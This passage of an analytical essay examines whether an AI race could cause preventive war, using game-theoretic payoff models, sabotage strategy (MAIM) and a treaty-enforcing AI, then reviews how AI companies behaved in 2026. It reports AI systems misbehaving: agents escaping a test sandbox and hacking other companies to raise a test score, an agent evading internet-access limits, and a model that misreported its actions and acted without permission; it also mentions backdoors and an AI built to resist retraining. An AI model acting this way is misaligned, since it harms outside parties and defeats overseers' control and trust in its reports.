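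So the attack can happen when both governments mean well by the standard applied to North and South, which requires only that they care for their own people. But this time one government deliberately fires missiles at the other, which might count as malice.

### Whether an attack from fear is misuse

The trailing state might attack without using AI, so the attack may fall outside the definition of misuse, though it would be strange to excuse a bombing for that reason. The attacker's intention matters more. An officer who aims a missile at a data centre means to destroy the machines and knows that the explosion will kill the night shift. Lawyers would class the officer's intent to kill those workers as oblique.

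One way to distinguish fear from malice is to ask whether the attacker would have held back if given a guarantee it trusted. The government in the example would have cancelled the strike for a reliable promise of 31 points, while an attacker that wanted to conquer or punish its neighbour would have gone ahead. By this standard, the government acted from fear, so the removal test leaves it in place.

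Fear of a rival's lead does not make an attack innocent. Aggressors have often claimed to act out of fear, sometimes sincerely. The United Nations Charter permits self-defence against an armed attack, and many lawyers would extend this to an imminent one, but not to another state's growing strength. A government that launched a surprise nuclear attack on cities would also be trying to kill millions of people to make itself safer, and it seems wrong to call that well-meaning. Competition is more clearly to blame when a government attacks a few buildings and the fighting grows into a nuclear war that neither side wanted.

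### Sabotage as a substitute for war

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to attack each other's AI projects but hope they can do so without a war. They argue that a state trying to dominate the world through AI threatens its rivals' survival whether it loses control of the AI or keeps it. The argument therefore applies even if the AI is aligned. Since rivals will not wait to find out what happens, they argue, each state should expect its rivals to disable any project that goes too far, and so should not begin one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, which is supposed to prevent nuclear war.

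Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly serious attacks. A state starts with spying, then secretly tampers with training data or has an insider damage a model, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It then moves to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power stations, and after that to missile strikes on data centres. They think missiles will probably be unnecessary because hacking is easier. They also doubt that a state could protect its project by building the data centre underground, which would take three to five times as long and still leave it exposed to insiders and hackers.

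Sabotage can be treated as a small war in which each side loses 2 points instead of 20. A fall of just over 4 percentage points in the trailing state's prospects would then be enough to provoke it, so states would attack much more often but do less damage each time. Whether this is safer than rare, large attacks depends on how often a small one leads to something worse.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a world in which states keep AI weak by threatening sabotage, and concludes that it would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and stop it. A front-runner that improves its computer security, even for ordinary reasons, makes both harder. Its rival may then decide to attack while it still can. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to agree to leave their data centres unfortified, build them away from cities, and make clear in advance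 what kind of project would provoke what kind of response.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe a similar dilemma. If spies can steal the front-runner's models, the rival keeps up and the front-runner gains little. If they can't, the rival has a reason to attack. They argue that a state could build superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence could do, didn't know about the project, or thought they had a good chance of finishing first. They consider secrecy unlikely because a project of that size needs huge data centres and a lot of electricity. Rivals would expect to win only in a race so close that nobody had time for safety work. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader.

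A war game is weak evidence, but Katzke and Futerman's reasoning helps explain why limited attacks are dangerous. A government that would never start a nuclear war might approve a cyberattack or conventional strike because it believed the other side would not respond with nuclear weapons.

### Whether a nuclear power would take the risk

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several good reasons to doubt that any government would order the strike. Superintelligence does not yet exist, and politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might fail to stop the project, and analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks would be enough. The leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over an activity that looks harmless. Researchers at RAND were also sceptical in *Six ways AI could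 cause the next big war, and why it probably won't* (2025).

Historical cases partly support the sceptics. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. States have bombed other countries' nuclear facilities, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but those countries had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

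Fearon himself has questioned whether AI could shift power as far as the example assumes. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he argues that a state could protect its nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat. If the trailing state can still destroy its rival's cities after the breakthrough, it is not at the front-runner's mercy, so it has much less reason to attack. The front-runner would still have a stronger economy and better conventional weapons, but the trailing state could tolerate that, as many countries do.

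Even with nuclear weapons, however, a strike can sometimes be rational. Suppose a limited strike costs the trailing state 5 points and restores an even balance worth 50, while a nuclear war would leave it with −300. If the state expects 25 points from waiting, striking has the higher expected value as long as the chance of nuclear war is below about 6 per cent. If it expects nothing from waiting, it will accept a chance of up to 13 per cent. If nuclear war were ten times as bad, these limits would fall to about 0.7 and 1.5 per cent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares this with the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war, and suggests that states might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if they could see its AI rapidly improving itself.

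Honest AI advisers make this problem harder. In other scenarios they help by warning governments of dangers they would rather avoid. Here, peace depends partly on leaders not taking superintelligence seriously, and a trustworthy adviser would correct that mistake, perhaps only months before the breakthrough. The adviser would also tell leaders if a strike was likely to fail or escalate, which might stop them, but it would have to tell them if a strike had a good chance of working too.

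The 2026 AI Frontiers essay *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* distinguishes in its title between a war started by AI and one started by humans. A preventive war would be started by humans, because people would decide to attack, even if AI was their reason.

What governments say about AI could matter too, since a rival has to judge what the front-runner will do with its lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that in September 2026 Donald Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States would stay ahead of China and everyone else. A Chinese official who took this literally would conclude that coming second meant losing everything. But there are reasons not to take it literally. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which it would be unlikely to do if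 it expected the winner to rule the world. China does not appear to be racing for superintelligence, at least in public, and the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI.

An AI race could also contribute to war indirectly. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. If a crisis over Taiwan began for other reasons, a state afraid of falling behind in AI would have one more reason to fight. Historians might never agree on how much AI had contributed to the war.

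### How much trust is enough

Katzke and Futerman think the danger of war is a reason to expect restraint. They model the race as a trust dilemma, or assurance game. Two states that both hold back get 10 points each, and two that both race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table fits their argument only if the payoffs are assigned this way.) In the earlier assurance game, restraint was better only if the other side was more than 50 per cent likely to hold back. With these payoffs, the threshold is about 11 per cent. Inspectors could therefore miss a good deal of cheating without giving either side a reason to race.

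The model depends on the lone racer getting only 2 points. Katzke and Futerman justify this low payoff by citing the risks of war, of losing control of the AI, and of whoever commands it overthrowing democracy at home. Aligned AI removes the risk of losing control. If that raised the lone racer's payoff from 2 to 12, the race would become a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would be enough to prevent the race. Alignment could therefore make a race more attractive to the front-runner and more frightening to its rival.

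In another of their examples, which has the same feature, the United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and that if it does not, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one. It regards the two outcomes as equally terrible, so it goes ahead. If alignment research eliminated the risk of losing control, the United States would go ahead with even less hesitation.

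The remaining risk of war may be enough to keep the lone racer's payoff low. But then, as in MAIM, the threat of attack prevents the race, and it works only if potential racers believe it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues, using a mathematical model, that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. If this is right, states would not need goodwill to stop, but they would still need a way to know that the others had stopped.

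### A treaty that an AI enforces

The strongest objection to this scenario is that aligned AI might solve the commitment problem. People cannot prove what they will want in five years, and no court can make a superpower keep its promises. An AI system has code and training records that others can inspect, and its makers might build it to keep a promise even after they stop wanting it to. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that AI judges trusted by both sides could enable agreements that states could not otherwise reach.

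In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, American and Chinese AI systems together design a new one, Consensus-1, to enforce a treaty between the two countries. Consensus-1 must put the treaty above any later orders and any attempt to retrain it. The Chinese system in the story is misaligned, so the treaty does not serve everyone it is supposed to, but two aligned systems could use the same method.

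In the worked example, a jointly built enforcer might guarantee each state 50 points. If it either protected the trailing state's 50 points or failed completely, it would need only a 60 per cent chance of success to make waiting as good as fighting. The front-runner should also accept, because without the treaty it will be attacked and end up with 30 points.

Even 60 per cent confidence could be hard to reach, however. Each government would have to check that the enforcer's real aims matched the treaty and that nobody had hidden a back door in its code or training data. Each would want its own AI to do the checking, since it has no reason to trust the other side's. But if the front-runner's systems are much more capable, they might hide something that the trailing state's systems cannot find. The method therefore works best when the two sides have similarly capable AI, which is also when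 they need it least. Governments would be wise to build the enforcer early, before either side has a large lead.

Both governments would also need to know that the approved system was the one running. Inspectors might seal the chips so that tampering would show, and count the chips that factories made to find any that had gone missing. The enforcer would need the power to act on violations, for instance by shutting down a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a more modest version, with joint off-switches and AI inspectors that report only whether a facility is complying.

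Katzke and Futerman cite research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors thorough enough to catch cheating also learn secrets that make a country easier to attack. An AI inspector might avoid this by examining everything, reporting one word and then erasing its records. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI, particularly if states keep it in separate buildings from their military systems. They acknowledge that this would change if developers learned to train such systems on fewer chips or across many sites. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The enforcer would then have to monitor far more than a few large data centres.

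The period before the enforcer starts work is also dangerous. The front-runner could agree to the treaty, drag out the negotiations and reach its breakthrough in the meantime. The trailing state would have to judge whether each delay was a technical problem or a trick while its chance of winning a war fell. It could insist that the front-runner stop its most advanced work until the enforcer was ready, but it would have to verify the pause with existing methods. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment device could change a state's incentives when its survival is at stake, though they were not discussing an AI with power over both sides.

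Such a system would also be unusual in having two sets of operators and having to refuse any order from either that would break the treaty. If the treaty contained a serious mistake, the operators might be unable to correct it unless they had agreed on a procedure for changing it. Some governments may prefer a risk of war to an agreement they can never leave. The same technology would also let a government bind itself to a threat, by building a system that was certain to attack if its rival passed some limit. If two governments did this with incompatible limits, war would be unavoidable.

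If the two sides can build the enforcer in time and check it well enough, the trailing state has no reason to strike, and the rivalry does not end in war. If they cannot, war still requires a shift in power so large and sudden that the front-runner cannot compensate its rival in advance, and a trailing state that believes a strike would work. A catastrophe also requires the strike to escalate. Under these conditions, competition alone could cause the war, because a state with no rival to fear would have nobody to attack. The war would not require a misaligned system, anyone who wants others to suffer, or an honest mistake.

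## What AI developers and governments did in 2026 after being warned

Several hopeful replies to these scenarios assume that rivals who understand a danger will stop in time. Carl Shulman, for example, expected honest advisers to get the major powers to act. AI developers had plenty of warning in 2026, much of it from their own employees, so their conduct is a partial test of that assumption. Their conduct cannot show whether competition alone could cause a catastrophe, because real AI systems misbehaved that year. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment in July and hacked into at least two other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

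A developer that hears a warning may hold back to its own disadvantage, offer to hold back if others do, or carry on. An offer is weak evidence that the developer is willing to hold back. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, each side does better if its rival holds back, whatever it plans to do itself, so a company that means to keep racing has as good a reason to call for a general slowdown as one that means to stop. A pause is better evidence if the developer actually loses something by it.

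### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It removed the promise on 24 February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe (quoted in Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

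These reasons concern other companies and the law, and none involves a misbehaving model. This is the clearest case in 2026 of competition alone making a developer less cautious.

Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy also illustrates a commitment problem. Semafor quotes a board member who described the old approach as tying the company to the mast. But unlike Ulysses, whose sailors had orders not to untie him, Anthropic could release itself by rewriting its own policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. The promise had lasted more than two years without producing the agreement on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. That counts against the idea that one firm's commitment to caution will slow its rivals, unless the rivals never found this one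 credible.

Anthropic did not restore the old promise later in the year. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would stop if it ever came to believe it could not build AI safely. That promise is looser because Anthropic itself judges whether the condition has been met.

In June Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed this as a pledge the company would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. A report summarised by Fudan University argued for such conditions on the grounds that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind without making the world much safer. It recommended that a pause cover well-resourced laboratories in several countries and include a way to verify that they have stopped.

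The fear of stopping alone fits both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, because restraining while a rival races gets 0 points in either. The offer to stop if others do implies an assurance game, because in a prisoner's dilemma a company would keep racing even if it were sure its rivals would stop.

### A letter asking for brakes

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their reason was that no single company or country could slow development alone (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Mowshowitz stresses that they did not ask anyone to change pace yet (*Frontier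 Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). OpenAI supported the aim and said AI might at some point advance so fast that the world would need to slow it down (quoted in Mowshowitz).

The letter is good evidence that people inside these companies understood the danger, or at least believed in it. But signing it required no sacrifice from a company, so it is weak evidence that they would act. Simon Willison lists Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories, and both already had some power to slow their own companies down.

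### What made companies pause

The companies held back some of their work several times between July and November.

| Company and time | What it held back | What prompted this | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of some training, and its largest planned training run | The attack on Hugging Face | It restarted the largest run on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Some cybersecurity tests and riskier training, for several weeks | Break-ins by its own models during tests | It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
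| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent that got round limits on internet access | By November it wrote of the pause in the past tense, without giving its length |
| OpenAI, late September | Release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and overstepping in internal tests | It hopes to train later models from the same base |
| Anthropic, autumn | The start of its next large training run, from November to January | No incident, according to Amodei | It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with safety in January |
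| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones, for 14 days | Concern about AI speeding up its own development | It may lengthen the wait |

The first four pauses were responses to misbehaving systems, and they show that companies can stop quickly. PYMNTS' *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" while it secured its research systems. It stopped reinforcement learning training, in which a model learns by trial and error. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

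However, a company has ordinary reasons to stop after an incident like this. Agents that hack into other businesses expose their owner to lawsuits, and customers do not want software that exceeds its instructions. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* cites a Wall Street Journal report that, in tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done and sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision to shelve it as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. He may well be right. Shelving the model was responsible, but it is little evidence of what OpenAI would do about a danger that had not yet affected its products.

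Short pauses may not slow a race much. OpenAI's largest training run was under way again ten days after the company announced the pause, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. In *Fortune* (2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called temporary changes of pace a good first step, but wanted a "predictable" and "verifiable" slowdown across the whole industry instead of case by case.

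### Amodei's proposal and the replies

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that companies should improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI and that, after the attack on Hugging Face, he feared a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

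His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. It made the other two, which would slow it down the most, conditional on other companies or governments.

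Altman agreed and said OpenAI would let evaluators in too. In a longer reply, reported in Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he said that "pacing" did not mean stopping, that competitive pressure could never justify recklessness, and that companies need not wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption. If he meant this literally, his position fits the high-risk range in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm gains by slowing down no matter what its rival does, rather than either of the two games.

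Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model would limit misuse, but a company could still use it to build the next one. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

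Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He agreed that a commercial race was likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but noted that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader gains from a slowdown that preserves everyone's position, and Amodei himself argued that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Such a slowdown is less of a sacrifice for the leader than for companies trying to catch up, though this doesn't make Amodei insincere.

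### Governments that would not slow down

Donald Trump refused to slow AI development. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* contrasts him with the heads of the AI companies, who were afraid. Trump claimed that whoever wins AI wins everything. If that is true, a competitor gains more by racing while the others hold back than by holding back with them, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma.

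On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies nonetheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei wrote that it supported industry-wide steps similar to his own first step. The accord is voluntary, and breaking it carries no legal penalty. Such an accord can help companies that would restrain themselves if they trusted each other, because auditors give them some grounds for trust, but it won't stop companies that would race even against a rival they trusted completely.

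The United States and China also agreed in September to hold talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the agreement. The channel could help prevent an accidental war, but it does not address the race, because it does not limit what either country may build.

China had its own reason to distrust calls for restraint. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Romero, called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. Amodei wanted international coordination while the United States kept its export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. The simple games start with two equal sides, so mutual restraint favours neither. But a country that slows down while behind may expect to stay behind, so it could reasonably reject terms that the leader considers fair.

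At the end of November, the companies were still asking for a law. In *Part 2*, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI can improve itself without people, and slow development at the frontier. But he called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

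### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic's delay is the most useful case for this question because Amodei said no safety incident had caused it. The company postponed pretraining by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

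Anthropic also began to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Amodei compared such waits to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. He wanted a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own wait was about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it wanted for everyone. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. A company might wait briefly on its own in an assurance game, to encourage others to join before it does more, or in a prisoner's dilemma, to gain a reputation for caution while giving up as little as possible.

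Tech Trenches gives reasons to think Anthropic gave up little. Nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training start. In October, before selling its shares, Anthropic had already told investors that it had put off pretraining by more than a month to protect the model against theft. It released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before the shares began trading. It also decides for itself which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule.

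Outsiders therefore can't measure the sacrifice, but a false statement to investors would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did delay something. There is also some evidence of a larger sacrifice earlier in the year. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months, though this too is his own estimate. The restraint he describes began in the same month that the company dropped its promise to pause, so Anthropic was evidently still somewhat willing to wait, though it no longer wanted to be bound to do so.

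In November, Pachocki published OpenAI's internal record of its models' perplexity, which measures how well they predict text (lower is better). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says companies usually guard such figures, and Pachocki admitted that they would help competitors. He proposed that developers agree on a perplexity limit and not cross it until they could better understand and monitor their systems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* notes that he did not specify what improvement would be enough or who would check it. Companies also train on different data and calculate perplexity in different ways, so a shared limit would be hard to apply.

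### Which game the companies are in

With the assurance payoffs used earlier, restraint is the better choice for a side that thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to restrain itself. OpenAI seemed to describe this situation in its November statement, when it complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards.

Embedded evaluators could help a company judge whether its rival is holding back. Suppose the company thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it is, and so races. Evaluators inside the rival always confirm restraint when it is real, but wrongly confirm it one time in four when the rival is secretly racing. If they confirm restraint, the chance that the rival is holding back rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25), or about 73 per cent, and restraint becomes the better choice for the company. Even evaluators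 who missed secret racing 60 per cent of the time would raise the chance to about 53 per cent, just above the level at which restraint is the better choice.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, agreed in October to evaluate Anthropic's models and safety practices, which is encouraging. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access an employee has, because both have secrets to protect. Evaluating a company also reassures its rivals more than the company itself. Evaluations of Anthropic can make OpenAI more willing to slow down, but Anthropic needs evaluators inside OpenAI to get the same reassurance.

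More rivals make the threshold harder to reach. Suppose a company has four rivals, restraint works only if all of them hold back, and their decisions are independent. If each is 80 per cent likely to hold back, the chance that all four will is 41 per cent. To reach the threshold, each has to be at least 84 per cent likely to hold back. If one rival is certain to race, the others have no reason to hold back, however much they trust one another, and all of them race, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma.

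That may be why Amodei wanted a law as well as inspectors, since a penalty can restrain developers even when trust doesn't. He wrote that a law was the only way to ensure widespread compliance, which suggests he expected at least one developer to race no matter what the others did.

The number of rivals that matter may be smaller. Romero thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. If so, each mainly has to trust the other, and 50 per cent is achievable. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by releasing no new top model until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own or someone else caught up. Anthropic postponed a training run that autumn, but it also released the November models. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington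 Post report that both companies had kept releasing advanced models despite their leaders' calls to slow down.

The companies' statements therefore mostly fit an assurance game, while their releases fit either an assurance game with too little trust or a prisoner's dilemma, because racing looks the same from outside in both. Companies would act differently in the two games only if they had solid proof that their main rivals had stopped, and no company had such proof by early December 2026. The closest thing to a plan for providing it was a standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intended to set up by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz.

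### Reasons to think the race is useful or the danger small

In its November statement, OpenAI also defends competition, arguing that it drives progress, gives people a choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Amodei believes competition can even improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this approach but answers that Anthropic has to build ever more powerful AI to set this example, which leads others to build it too.

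UA.News points out that an agreement between competitors to slow down could count as an illegal cartel, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. It also cites Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, who argued that a slower race would help the laboratories financially because each new advance costs far more than the last. On this view, the companies might want mutual restraint even if they did not fear their systems. But a shared wish for higher profits would not make the restraint last, because each member of a cartel can profit by breaking the agreement, which is a standard example of the prisoner's dilemma.

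David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that favoured it. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubted this explanation. He said companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of sight, whereas the argument over AI was loud and public, and business had less influence on it than usual.

Others think there is less to fear. Jensen Huang disagreed that the industry needed to slow down, though as head of the chip maker Nvidia he has a financial interest in its growth. Tech Trenches complains that AI companies have been calling their products too dangerous since 2019. If these critics are right, the warning was wrong, and companies that kept releasing models in 2026 were not ignoring a real danger. Public statements by Amodei and Altman suggest that they did believe the danger was serious. The year's events are therefore evidence about whether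 rivals stop when they hold that belief, but not about whether the belief is correct.

Nothing that happened in 2026 was a catastrophe, but the removal test can still be applied to the year's restraint. If every system had been aligned, there would have been no attack on Hugging Face and no deceptive GPT-6.1 Astra, and most of the pauses would have had no cause. Anthropic would still have had the same reasons to drop its promise in February, because that decision depended only on competition. In a race between aligned systems, developers would have to stop because of a forecast, without a frightening incident to persuade them. Anthropic's pauses of six weeks and fourteen days were of that kind. Tech Trenches notes that the company also held back the general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improved, and UNN reports that it delayed the full internal deployment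 of a frontier model. Neither outlet names an incident as the reason.
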